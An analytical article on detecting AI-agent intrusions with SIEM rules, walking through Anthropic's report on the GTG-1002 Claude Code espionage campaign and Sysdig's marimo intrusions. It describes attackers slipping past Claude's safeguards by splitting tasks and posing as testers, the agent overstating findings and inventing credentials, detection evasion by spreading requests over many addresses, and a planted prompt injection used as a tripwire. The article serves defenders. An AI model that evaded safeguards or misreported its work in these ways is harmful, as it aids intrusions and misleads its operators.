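# Detecting attacks by AI agents in security monitoring: behavioural fingerprints and the limits of rules written for human intruders

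## How a security-monitoring rule works and what it assumes about the intruder

Security monitoring means collecting the records that an organisation's computers, networks and online services produce, known as logs or telemetry, and searching them for signs of a break-in. Software does most of the searching. It compares the logs with detection rules, which are conditions that defenders wrote in advance, and raises an alert when the logs meet one of them. A human analyst then investigates the alert.

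Most security-monitoring rules assume that the intruder is a person, or a simple program that a person has started. By 2025 some intruders were working with AI agents instead. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result. Several security vendors argue that rules written for human intruders miss agents. Whether they are right depends on fairly small details of how a rule counts activity.

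### From log entry to analyst

When someone sends a username and a wrong password to a company's server, the server refuses the login and writes a line to its log with the time, the sender's network address, the account name and the result. A single failed login means very little, since people often mistype passwords.

The line then goes to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers an organisation's logs in one place and runs the detection rules over them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe the process in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). The SIEM first makes the logs comparable, because one product may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", and clocks in different time zones record different times. It then queries the combined data, either at regular intervals or on request, and presents the results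 as dashboards, reports or alerts.

Here is a complete rule for one familiar pattern, an intruder who guesses passwords until one works:

```
Count:      failed logins
Group by:   source address
Window:     5 minutes
Condition:  10 or more failures, then a successful login
            from the same address inside the window
Action:     raise an alert
```

Here is a short invented log to run the rule on. The last column shows the number the SIEM keeps in memory for each address.

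| Time | Source address | Account | Result | Failures from this address in the past 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:00 | 203.0.113.7 | admin | failed | 1 |
| 08:14:09 | 203.0.113.7 | admin | failed | 2 |
| 08:14:15 | 198.51.100.20 | mwhite | failed | 1 |
| 08:14:21 | 203.0.113.7 | admin | failed | 3 |
| 08:14:30 | 198.51.100.20 | mwhite | success | 1 |
| 08:14:34 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 4 |
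| 08:14:50 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 5 |
| 08:15:02 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 6 |
| 08:15:20 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 7 |
| 08:15:41 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 8 |
| 08:16:03 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 9 |
| 08:16:30 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | failed | 10 |
| 08:17:02 | 203.0.113.7 | backup | success | 10: alert |

The rule fires once, at 08:17:02. It does not fire for the user mwhite, who mistyped a password and got it right fifteen seconds later, well short of the threshold. If the same ten failures had been spread over six minutes, or had come from two addresses with five each, the rule would not have fired, although the attacker would still have got into the account.

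The thresholds of ten failures and five minutes are both judgement calls. *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, suggests 10 to 15 failures within 5 to 10 minutes, which each organisation can adjust. Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success* (2020, last revised September 2026), a rule in production use, needs five failures and a success from one address within five seconds. Hardly anybody types five passwords in five seconds, so this rule mainly catches software. Detection Wiki's *SecurityEvent* rule counts by account, while the other two examples count by address, and it allows an hour for five failures and a success. All of these are reasonable rules for detecting password guessing, but they would catch rather different intruders.

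An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether to investigate it and how urgently. Under Elastic's instructions, the analyst checks which account the guesses targeted, whether the address is inside the company or on the internet, what other alerts the same users and machine have set off in the past 48 hours, and whether the account runs scheduled tasks. If the activity still looks suspicious, the analyst asks the account's owner about it.

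The cause is often harmless. A backup program whose password has expired will keep trying the old one until an administrator enters the new one, which produces many failures and then a success from a single address. Elastic lists expired passwords among the harmless causes and tags its own rule as high in noise. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that rules that are too insensitive miss real attacks, while rules that are too sensitive produce so many false positives (alerts from harmless activity) that analysts overlook real attacks or get to them late. The agencies think oversensitive rules are the more common problem.

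### Three families of detection

Password guessing is one pattern among hundreds, and counting is one method among several. Defenders mostly combine three.

The simplest rules look for known indicators, such as a network address that an earlier attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Organisations share lists of these as threat intelligence, and the SIEM checks each new log line against them. A match is strong evidence of an attack. But somebody has to have seen the indicator before, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the tools already on the machine may leave no malicious file to match. In its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the large security company CrowdStrike reported that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020.

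The next family consists of rules on techniques, including the password rule. That rule describes the act of guessing, so the address the guesses come from and the program that sends them do not matter. Defenders keep track of such acts with a shared vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques grounded in real-world observations. A tactic is a goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and each has a number. Brute-force guessing is T1110, with sub-techniques for guessing many passwords against one account and for trying one common password against many accounts. Elastic's rule is labelled with these numbers, so an analyst new to the rule can tell what it is meant to catch. The version that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced in October 2026 contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques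 for company networks, grouped under 15 tactics, along with 703 strategies for detecting them. It also adds techniques that involve AI.

The remaining family of rules uses baselines, which are records of what is normal for an account or a machine. The SIEM flags departures from them. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when Denning proposed in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* that a system could find break-ins by building a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour and watching audit records for abnormal use. Baselines need no prior knowledge of the attack, but they need a lot of history and work best on accounts with regular patterns of use.

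### The person the rules have in mind

Rules based on regular habits make assumptions about people, some of them explicit. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Accounts* includes an adjustable setting, "OfficeHoursWindow", for the normal working hours of engineers at industrial plants. Sites that work in shifts are supposed to widen it. ATT&CK's monitoring advice, in a copy that Y-Security hosts, treats logins outside business hours as suspicious, along with a user who has an active session but has not entered the building.

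A person is also in only one place at a time. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, the documentation of a SIEM product, includes an example alert for an account that logs in from five countries within ten minutes. No traveller can do that, but a program that runs in several data centres can, and it may be authorised to. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* suggests a related limit on how many separate machines one user logs in to within a set time.

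Rules also assume that the intruder works at human speed. Systems of the 1980s and 1990s built user profiles partly from typing rate and how fast a user issued commands, and every threshold that counts events within a set number of minutes still relies on a guess about pace.

The password rule also assumes that the intruder has few addresses, because it counts failures by source address. Defenders know this weakness. In *Writing advanced sigma rules*, a SIEM Rules guide to a vendor-neutral format for detection rules, David Greenwood points out that five failures from an address with earlier successful logins may be innocent, while five failures from five new addresses point to an attack. His own example counts failures by account.

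The rule also assumes that each wrong password takes up the intruder's time and patience. For somebody guessing by hand, a threshold forces a choice between going fast enough to set off the alert and going so slowly that the work is hardly worth it. Software can guess slowly without using up anyone's patience, and this was true of simple scripts long before anybody connected a language model to a login page.

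Finally, some rules match only if the steps of an attack happen in a fixed order. Graylog's example is a user who disables the antivirus program and then downloads an executable file. Greenwood advises against requiring a fixed order in most cases, because a rule that matches both events in any order within the same few minutes finds nearly the same attacks and runs more efficiently.

Most of these assumptions were already unreliable for ordinary automation, and defenders had found ways around several of them. The remaining question is what, if anything, AI agents add to the problem.

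### A person, a script and an agent

*Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026), a blog post for the security-monitoring vendor LimaCharlie, gives the answer that practitioners repeat most often. It draws on a podcast conversation with Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and describes three kinds of intruder. A person works at an irregular pace, with time to think between commands. A script runs a fixed list of steps at machine speed with almost perfectly even timing, and breaks when it meets something its author did not foresee. An agent runs commands quickly but pauses for uneven intervals while the model works out what to do next. When a step fails, it backs up and tries another way, so its path differs from one run to the next.

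Ballmer argues from this that simple thresholds built around the pace of a person or a script "will systematically miss agentic activity", because reconnaissance takes a person minutes, a script seconds, and an agent something in between. Signatures that match a fixed sequence of steps also do poorly, because agents don't follow one.

The speed half of the claim seems too strong. A rule such as "ten or more failures in five minutes" sets a minimum failure rate but no maximum. If a defender sets that minimum just above what a person can do, the rule catches anything faster than a person, including an agent that is slower than a script. An agent could stay below a threshold set at script speed, like Elastic's five failures in five seconds, but only if it decides on each guess separately. It could instead write and run a small script, and its logged activity would then look like a script's.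 Ballmer offers no measurements, though researchers who run honeypots (decoy systems that record what their visitors do) have measured the timing differences.

The part about paths is better supported, since a rule that requires step A before step B will miss any intruder who does B first, including many humans.

Other vendors make the same general complaint but disagree about the solution. In *AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For*, Chelmo (2026) calls rules that link several events "handcrafted hypotheses" from a time when most accounts belonged to people, and argues that nobody can write a rule for every way an agent might behave. Chelmo recommends behavioural baselines, which the author's employer, Exabeam, sells. In SC Media's *AI is changing the game for cyber defenders*, Evan Powell counts behavioural analytics among the older tools that AI-assisted attackers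 get past. Powell, who founded a company that applies deep learning to security data, recommends that approach instead. Neither article contains data that would settle the disagreement.

Rules written for human intruders may still detect AI agents. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues in the programme of *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, MITRE's conference about ATT&CK, that attackers have used largely the same small set of techniques for years and that the impression of constant change is mostly an illusion. If agents use those techniques too, a rule that describes a technique should fire whether a person or an agent uses it. In that case the trouble might come after the alert, when an analyst mistakes an agent's work for a person's, or has no time left because harmless agents keep setting off the same rules. The intrusions and experiments of 2025 and 2026 can be used to distinguish these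 possibilities, because in several of them the defenders published what their rules did.

### How long the analysts have

Triage has to be quick, whoever the intruder is. CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the first move from there to other systems (lateral movement). Among financially motivated criminals, the average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike reports the last drop as a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a cut of about 40% in time. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds.

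The detection process described above can be too slow for these breakout times. A five-minute counting window lasts about a sixth as long as an average breakout. If the SIEM runs its query every five minutes, a 27-second breakout can be over before the next query runs, and certainly before anybody has phoned the account's owner. Some attackers do not need to break out at all. In one 2025 case, a criminal group persuaded an employee of an American law firm to grant remote access to a workstation, and tried to copy files out within four minutes. A firewall blocked the first attempt, and CrowdStrike's analysts caught the second before it finished.

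Organisations can let security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software act on its own, for instance by isolating a machine or revoking a password as soon as a rule fires. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* advises caution about this, because a badly tuned response cuts off legitimate users and disrupts the organisation's own services. False positives therefore do more harm when the response is automatic, and AI agents seem to be increasing the number of things to check. In August CrowdStrike (2026) reported that AI agents were triggering 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity was, and that this made malicious behaviour harder to distinguish from expected behaviour.

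The 29 minutes mainly reflects the speed of human intruders, not AI agents. CrowdStrike describes the intrusions that were spreading in 2025 as direct, human-driven attacks, and found that AI mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster. Its annual threat-hunting report covered only intrusions with human hands on the keyboard until the August 2026 edition, which added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Attacks with little human supervision were still rare in 2025, though CrowdStrike had evidence that some intruders were already running them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

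## The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign, as seen by the model's provider

In September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that intruders were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, the company's label for a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

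Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to the announcement accompanying Anthropic's report. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people also had to build the framework that ran the agent, and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90% estimate seems to cover the attacks once they were running, but not that preparation.

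Anthropic could see what the group sent to Claude and what Claude sent back, but not the victims' networks. It did not name the victims or publish any of their logs. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model's provider can detect an agent, but it provides little evidence about whether the targets' detection rules missed it.

### How Anthropic noticed

The methods the group used to get around Claude's safeguards also made the campaign harder to spot. Its framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

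Logan Graham, who heads an Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave more detail to a congressional hearing that December. His written statement is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The group used many accounts, each working on a piece of an attack, and sent its traffic through a network that hid its origin. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Its automated checks included YARA rules, which security teams normally use to describe patterns in malware, and classifiers that flag requests related to cyberattacks. One of these checks prompted a human investigation, but Graham did not specify which. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations.

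The process resembles SIEM alert triage, but it was slower than the intrusions. In one example from Anthropic's report, the agent took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and start exploring the internal network, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. A provider that needs up to two weeks can stop a campaign, but many of the break-ins may be over by then.

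Provider-side detection also works only if the attackers use that provider's model, so Anthropic would have had nothing to detect if the group had run its own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state group to build something in-house, and that she suspected this one wanted to be seen.

### The six phases from both sides

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The table compares what the company could see with what a target's logs could have held. The right-hand column is an inference from MITRE's catalogue entry, which matches the campaign to ATT&CK techniques, and from what servers and databases ordinarily record.

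| Phase | What Anthropic could see | What a target's logs could have held |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | The name of a target; the false story about defensive testing | Nothing |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Requests to catalogue several organisations' systems at the same time | Scans of its internet addresses; visits to its websites by an automated browser |
| 3. Finding and using a flaw | Research on the flaw, exploit code, a report for the operator | Unusual requests to a public server; connections from that server to an unfamiliar address |
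| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Stolen credentials; notes on which of them opened which systems | Reads of configuration files; logins to databases, internal services and logging systems, some of them failed |
| 5. Collecting data | Two to six hours of queries and sorting, with large inputs and short outputs | Queries on tables of user accounts; a new local account; a large download |
| 6. Documentation | Files listing services, credentials and stolen data | Nothing from the agent; perhaps later logins by other people |

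The agent ran on the attackers' side. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis from Anthropic (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. It connected the agent to open-source tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models use outside software. Endpoint detection at a target could therefore have found the effects of fairly common hacking tools, but not the agent.

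Some of the activity in a victim's logs may also have come from people rather than the agent. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams after the first intrusion, so the same stolen account could have shown an agent's behaviour at first and a person's later.

One assumption about human intruders, that they keep regular working hours, largely held. Klein said the usage logs showed a group that worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the group took lunch breaks. For a target on the American east coast in September, the Chinese working day runs from nine in the evening to six in the morning, so a rule on logins outside office hours could have fired. For a target in East Asia, the same logins would have looked normal. An agent can work at any hour, but this one needed people to start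 it and approve its next steps.

### A request rate that only the provider could see

Anthropic's main evidence that the model was working autonomously is its speed. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. The announcement originally said thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected it the next day. The corrected rate is too fast for a person typing into Claude Code, so it rules out ordinary interactive use, but a simple script could easily reach it. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it was writing out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

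These requests were messages to the model, not actions at a target. In an invented example, if the group sent three requests per second, divided evenly among 30 targets, each target would account for one request every ten seconds. If half of those requests were for writing code or sorting data on the attackers' own machines, the target would receive one action every 20 seconds, or 15 in five minutes. If those were spread evenly over a web server, a database and a login service, each log would gain about five entries. A person could work at that pace, and a rule that needs ten events in five minutes would not fire.

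Conversely, a single request can start a network scanner that opens thousands of connections, and the target would then record a burst far above human speed. A rule for scanning should catch this, but the log would look the same whether an agent or a person had started the scanner.

The group had divided its work among many accounts, each of which showed only part of the traffic, so even Anthropic's investigators had to link the accounts to see the whole campaign.

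### Credentials that did not work

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some credentials it said it had obtained did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Graham said it also reported successes that had not happened. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

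A login attempt with an invented password leaves a failure in the target's log, so these mistakes could in principle reveal an agent. Anthropic did not publish how many bad credentials there were, or whether anyone tried them on a target. Some attempts seem likely, since the agent tested credentials on every system it could find in phase 4.

Failed logins with made-up credentials would still be a weak signal. A few of them, each tried once on a different system, would stay below the thresholds of the usual password-guessing rules. Human intruders cause the same failures when they try stolen passwords that the owners have since changed. A login under an account name that has never existed is a bit more suspicious, although typing errors and password-guessing software produce those too. A better clue would be a web server that suddenly tries to log in to a database it has never used. A baseline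 rule can catch that even if the agent has a working password.

Errors may be more useful when combined with other evidence. In October 2025, the security company Volexity concluded that a different group, believed to have links to China, was using language models. In the passage quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity based this conclusion on the group's nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of its campaigns, and warned that no single data point could be conclusive.

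### The dispute over missing indicators

Unlike Volexity's report, Anthropic's did not include indicators that other organisations could check their own logs against, and security researchers objected almost at once. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". In another post, quoted in a BleepingComputer article archived by the AI Incident Database, he guessed that defenders should see no effect, because existing rules would most likely work on open-source tools.

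In a more detailed complaint reprinted by The Stack, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said the report had no domains, file hashes or mapping to ATT&CK, and gave response teams no way to identify an AI agent in their networks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failures that defenders could learn from.

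Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to give them to the general public. Graham told Congress the same thing a month later and said the recipients included other leading AI developers.

This answers part of the criticism, but organisations outside those agreements still could not check whether the group had visited them. Djnn's question about recognising an agent remains open even for organisations inside them, because an address identifies the attackers' server but not what was controlling it.

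Beaumont's point about existing detections matters more for the argument over human-oriented rules, and the tools the group used make it plausible. But the group got into several targets and took data, so either the rules there raised no alerts or nobody acted on the alerts in time. Lee disagrees with Beaumont and argues in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, that current defences are not built for an attack like this. The victims' alerts would do much to settle the disagreement, but Anthropic had none to publish.

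### MITRE's catalogue and its gap

MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in the April 2026 release, providing the mapping that djnn wanted. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them familiar, such as scanning, exploiting a public-facing application and logging in with valid accounts. One is specifically about obtaining AI tools, but the group did that outside the targets' networks, where no target could log it. A defender who worked through the list would mostly be checking rules that should already exist.

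Guru and colleagues think this kind of list misses what made the campaign dangerous. They mapped 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. Yet by their count it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more. It differed in that its agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no number for this. This result is partly built into the score, because one of the score's three components is how much the model contributed to the harm. The technique counts do not depend on the score, though.

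Anthropic is developing detection signals for long chains of autonomous steps, agents' own decisions to change direction, and attacks that run through MCP tools. A provider can look for these in a model's sessions, but a target has to infer them from their effects. Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could describe such behaviour. In October 2026 MITRE added another AI-assisted campaign to ATT&CK, a breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

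### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

GTG-1002 was already an escalation from the large extortion operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August. That operation also used Claude Code, but people still directed the work. By the time of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, criminals and political activists had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Publicly available attack frameworks now provide much of what the group had to build for itself.

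The most difficult development for a provider is the use of stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call Claude. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A proxy switched between them, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

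Request rates are weaker evidence when an attacker uses a company's stolen API key, because the company may have good reasons to send Claude several requests per second, and the attacker's requests can be hard to distinguish from its own. The provider can still examine the content of the requests. The key's owner might also notice usage that nobody in the company can explain. Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as seriously as any other production credential.

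The 2026 report includes indicators such as attackers' network addresses and domains, which partly answers the earlier criticism. It also describes a Russian espionage group that used agents to test whether security products could detect its malware, and to rewrite and rebuild the malware until they couldn't. A file fingerprint shared among defenders might therefore stop matching within a day, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such indicators.

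Rules that detect techniques should last longer. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and that the attackers got in through stolen credentials, unpatched devices, phishing and other methods that defenders already know. But some of the breaches were complete within two or three hours, so analysts would still have had to act on the alerts quickly.

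## The May 2026 marimo intrusions: rules that count by source address

Anthropic could read the messages between GTG-1002 and its agent but had no logs from the targets. On 10 May 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an intruder's commands as they reached the attacked machines, but never saw what was producing them. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) concluded from the commands that an AI agent had carried out the later stages, and called it the first such intrusion that Sysdig's researchers had captured. Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells detection software and rules, so the company benefits if customers think their existing rules are out of date. But he printed many of the commands, so readers can check his reasoning.

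The intruder got in through marimo, a free program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. A flaw in versions up to 0.20.4 let anyone who could reach a marimo server run commands on it without logging in. According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (April 2026), attackers were exploiting the flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
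|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the marimo server |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching it for stored credentials |
| 19:26:31 | Made the first call to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a stolen access key |
| 19:26:52 | Asked AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, for an SSH login key |
| 19:30:30 | Used that key to log in to a bastion, a server that acts as the gateway to an internal network |
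| 19:31:40 | Read a file on the bastion that held a database password |
| 19:31:53 | Asked the database for a list of its tables |
| 19:32:01 | Read a table called "credential" |
| 19:32:23 | Copied six tables with a single command |

Clark summarises the whole chain as taking under an hour, but these times add up to 69 minutes, and The Hacker News reported "a little over an hour". Most of that was a 48-minute wait that Clark reports between the end of the marimo session and the first AWS call. The intruder took 67 minutes to reach the bastion, more than twice CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for criminal breakouts in 2025. But once the AWS calls began, the rest of the chain took less than six minutes, including 113 seconds of work on the bastion.

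### Twelve calls from eleven addresses

AWS logs each call with its time, source address and access key. The intruder requested the SSH key 12 times in 22 seconds from 11 addresses, so one address made two calls and the other ten made one each. The requests passed through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code in Cloudflare's data centres around the world, and left from whichever location handled them.

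Suppose the defender had this rule:

```
Count:      requests for a stored secret
Group by:   source address
Window:     5 minutes
Condition:  10 or more requests
Action:     raise an alert
```

The next table shows the results of running the rule on the burst, first as written and then with "source address" replaced by "access key". Clark gives the number of calls, the number of addresses and the duration. The even spacing and the order of the addresses are invented.

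| Time | Source address | Count for this address | Count for the access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:26:52 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 19:26:54 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 19:26:56 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 19:26:58 | D | 1 | 4 |
| 19:27:00 | E | 1 | 5 |
| 19:27:02 | F | 1 | 6 |
| 19:27:04 | C | 2 | 7 |
| 19:27:06 | G | 1 | 8 |
| 19:27:08 | H | 1 | 9 |
| 19:27:10 | I | 1 | 10: alert |
| 19:27:12 | J | 1 | 11 |
| 19:27:14 | K | 1 | 12 |

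When the rule counts by address, the count never goes above two, so the rule does not fire. Lowering the threshold to two would raise an alert for any program that asked for a password twice in five minutes. When the rule counts by access key, it fires 18 seconds into the burst at the original threshold. The same thing happens at the bastion, where the intruder used one SSH key to open eight sessions from six addresses, so no address can have opened more than three.

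The alert might still come too late to help. If the SIEM runs the rule every five minutes, the alert could arrive as late as 19:32:10, after the intruder had read the credential table.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the attacker being an agent. A simple script can send its calls through the same service, and Clark lists spreading requests over many addresses among the things that sophisticated scripts also do. Clark says that the spreading defeated detection by source address, but doesn't say which rules were running, whether any of them fired, or whether the marimo server was a decoy. The example therefore shows that a rule of this kind would miss this traffic, but not that a real organisation's rule did.

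### The cost of grouping by credential

A company might have 40 web servers, each with its own address, that all use one access key. Whenever the company releases a new version of its website, the servers restart and each requests the database password from Secrets Manager. The log then shows 40 requests from 40 addresses with one key. At five releases a day, the rule that counts by key produces five false alerts a day, while the rule that counts by address produces none. The traffic also looks very much like the intruder's, with one credential, many addresses, and one or two requests from each.

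If the company exempted the shared key from the rule, an intruder who broke into any of the 40 servers could steal the key and use it without triggering the rule.

Real rules tend to have extra conditions to reduce such alerts, and these would probably have missed the intruder. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* (2024) groups requests by user, as the improved rule above does. But its current version fires only when a user reads 20 different secrets within about six minutes, and the intruder made only 12 requests, apparently all for the same secret. Even with this threshold, Elastic tags the rule as high in noise, because applications starting up and automated deployment systems also read many secrets at once.

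Elastic's *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* comes closer. It groups activity by access key in half-hour windows and raises an alert when a key is used from several addresses, but only if those addresses span at least two network operators and two cities and the key is used with more than one AWS service. The intruder used two services, but Cloudflare operates all 11 addresses, so the rule would probably not have fired. Elastic explains how to loosen the condition, which could have let the rule catch the burst if location data placed the addresses in different cities.

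Elastic had good reason to be strict. In *[Rule Tuning] AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* (2026), the Elastic contributor imays11 reported that the rule was still producing about 2,000 alerts a day after several adjustments, apparently across many customers' data. The change, which Elastic adopted in March, two months before the intrusion, added the requirement for more than one service and excluded people who had logged in through the AWS website, since their address changes whenever they switch networks or turn on a VPN. Shared credentials cause the same problem. Elastic's *AWS IAM User Console Login from Multiple Geolocations* warns that shared accounts will trigger it and calls sharing them an "anti-pattern".

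Some rules do not count events. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* (2026), created a month before the intrusion, fires the first time a long-term key is used from a given address. If the stolen key was long-term, the rule would have matched the first AWS call, four minutes before the intruder reached the bastion. It would also fire when employees travel or new build machines are installed, and it would fire often in an organisation that keeps adding servers.

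The rule in Jones's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* seems better suited to shared credentials. It fires when a user reads a particular secret for the first time in 15 days. The 40 web servers would not set it off, provided they restarted at least every two weeks, because they always read the same database password. It would fire if a web application's key were suddenly used to read the SSH key to a bastion. The rule would fail only if the stolen key belonged to something that regularly read that SSH key, and Clark does not say what the stolen key was normally used for.

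### Agent, script or person?

A script could have produced the speed and the many addresses, so Clark looks for signs that something was composing the commands during the intrusion. Clark finds four, each of which has other possible explanations.

Nothing on the bastion identified the application that owned the database, yet the intruder copied six tables whose names roughly matched those in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The exception was "credential", which appears in no released version of Langflow. Clark reads this as a model guessing from general knowledge.

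But the intruder had asked the database for its table names eight seconds before reading that table. Clark's remark that the attack "landed on a credential table" suggests that "credential" was on the list, in which case the intruder didn't need to guess. A person would have picked out such a promising name, and a script could have searched the list for words like "credential" and "key". Someone who knew similar products could also have made an educated guess. Flowise's *v1.3.0 Migration Guide*, for example, explains that Flowise keeps its users' API keys in its database. The table names are therefore weak evidence for an agent in particular.

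One block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The comment is harder to explain with a prewritten script, because it describes an open-ended decision. A person might write it, but Clark argues that nobody could have written it while working from six addresses "at sub-second cadence".

That argument is weaker than it looks. The same paragraph of the report gives the pace as one block every ten seconds, and the five command times that Clark prints are 18, 13, 8 and 22 seconds apart. Cloudflare's service was changing the addresses, so a person would not have had to switch between them. The uneven gaps fit Ballmer's description of an agent that pauses while the model decides what to do next. They would also fit a person pasting in commands, including the comment, that a chatbot had written, though that person would have had to be quick.

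The commands formatted their output for a program. They printed separators between results and turned off the feature that shows long output one screen at a time. One command ran six database queries. Some limited the output to 30 or 40 lines, and many discarded error messages. All of this helps an agent because its model has to read whatever comes back and can take in only a limited amount of text.

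Clark admits that a well-written script might have any one of these features, but thinks that the combination of five is conclusive. The features are not independent, however, because most of them follow from the fact that a program was collecting the output. An ordinary script that runs commands on a remote machine would need several of them for the same reason. The limit on output is the most unusual, since a thief would normally want everything. The intruder applied it to the first look at the credential table but not to the final copy, as one would expect from something that checked a sample before taking the rest. Clark also says that every command discarded its errors, but the printed commands that list the tables and read the credential table keep them.

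**Results reused in later commands.** The intruder took the database password from a file and used it 13 seconds later, and chose the SSH key from a list of secrets received 20 seconds earlier. People routinely reuse results this way, and Clark concedes that a script could too, if its author had written code to interpret each result.

An agent is still the simplest explanation for the four signs together. A fixed script would probably not contain the comment, and a person typing unaided would probably not produce such neatly packaged commands every 8 to 22 seconds. A person approving or relaying a language model's commands is harder to rule out. The distinction does not matter for the rules on access keys and secrets, because all of these intruders would have left the same entries in the AWS log.

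### The second marimo intrusion

On 29 May Sysdig recorded another intruder who used the same marimo flaw. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder escaped from the container, the isolated environment in which marimo was running, and took control of the host machine. The intruder then used a service account's token to copy every secret stored in the Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together.

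Clark traces both the break-in and the later use of the stolen token to one address. If this intruder had made 12 quick requests for secrets, a rule that counted by address would have fired as readily as one that counted by credential. Some attackers choose to send requests from many addresses, but an agent doesn't have to.

The evidence for an agent was also different. Sysdig had planted text in an error message that the server returned, and the intruder sent a request to the address mentioned in it. Text written to change what an agent does is called prompt injection. It is usually used to attack agents, but Sysdig used it to check for one. Clark argues that a person would skip over such text, but a curious person might not, and an ordinary web crawler follows any address it finds. Whether the request rules out a crawler depends on how much of the text the intruder had to understand, and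 Clark does not publish the wording.

The intruder also sent harmless messages to test its method of delivering code before sending anything real, and it labelled each part of its output. Careful programmers do both, and Clark puts more weight on how the intruder chose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

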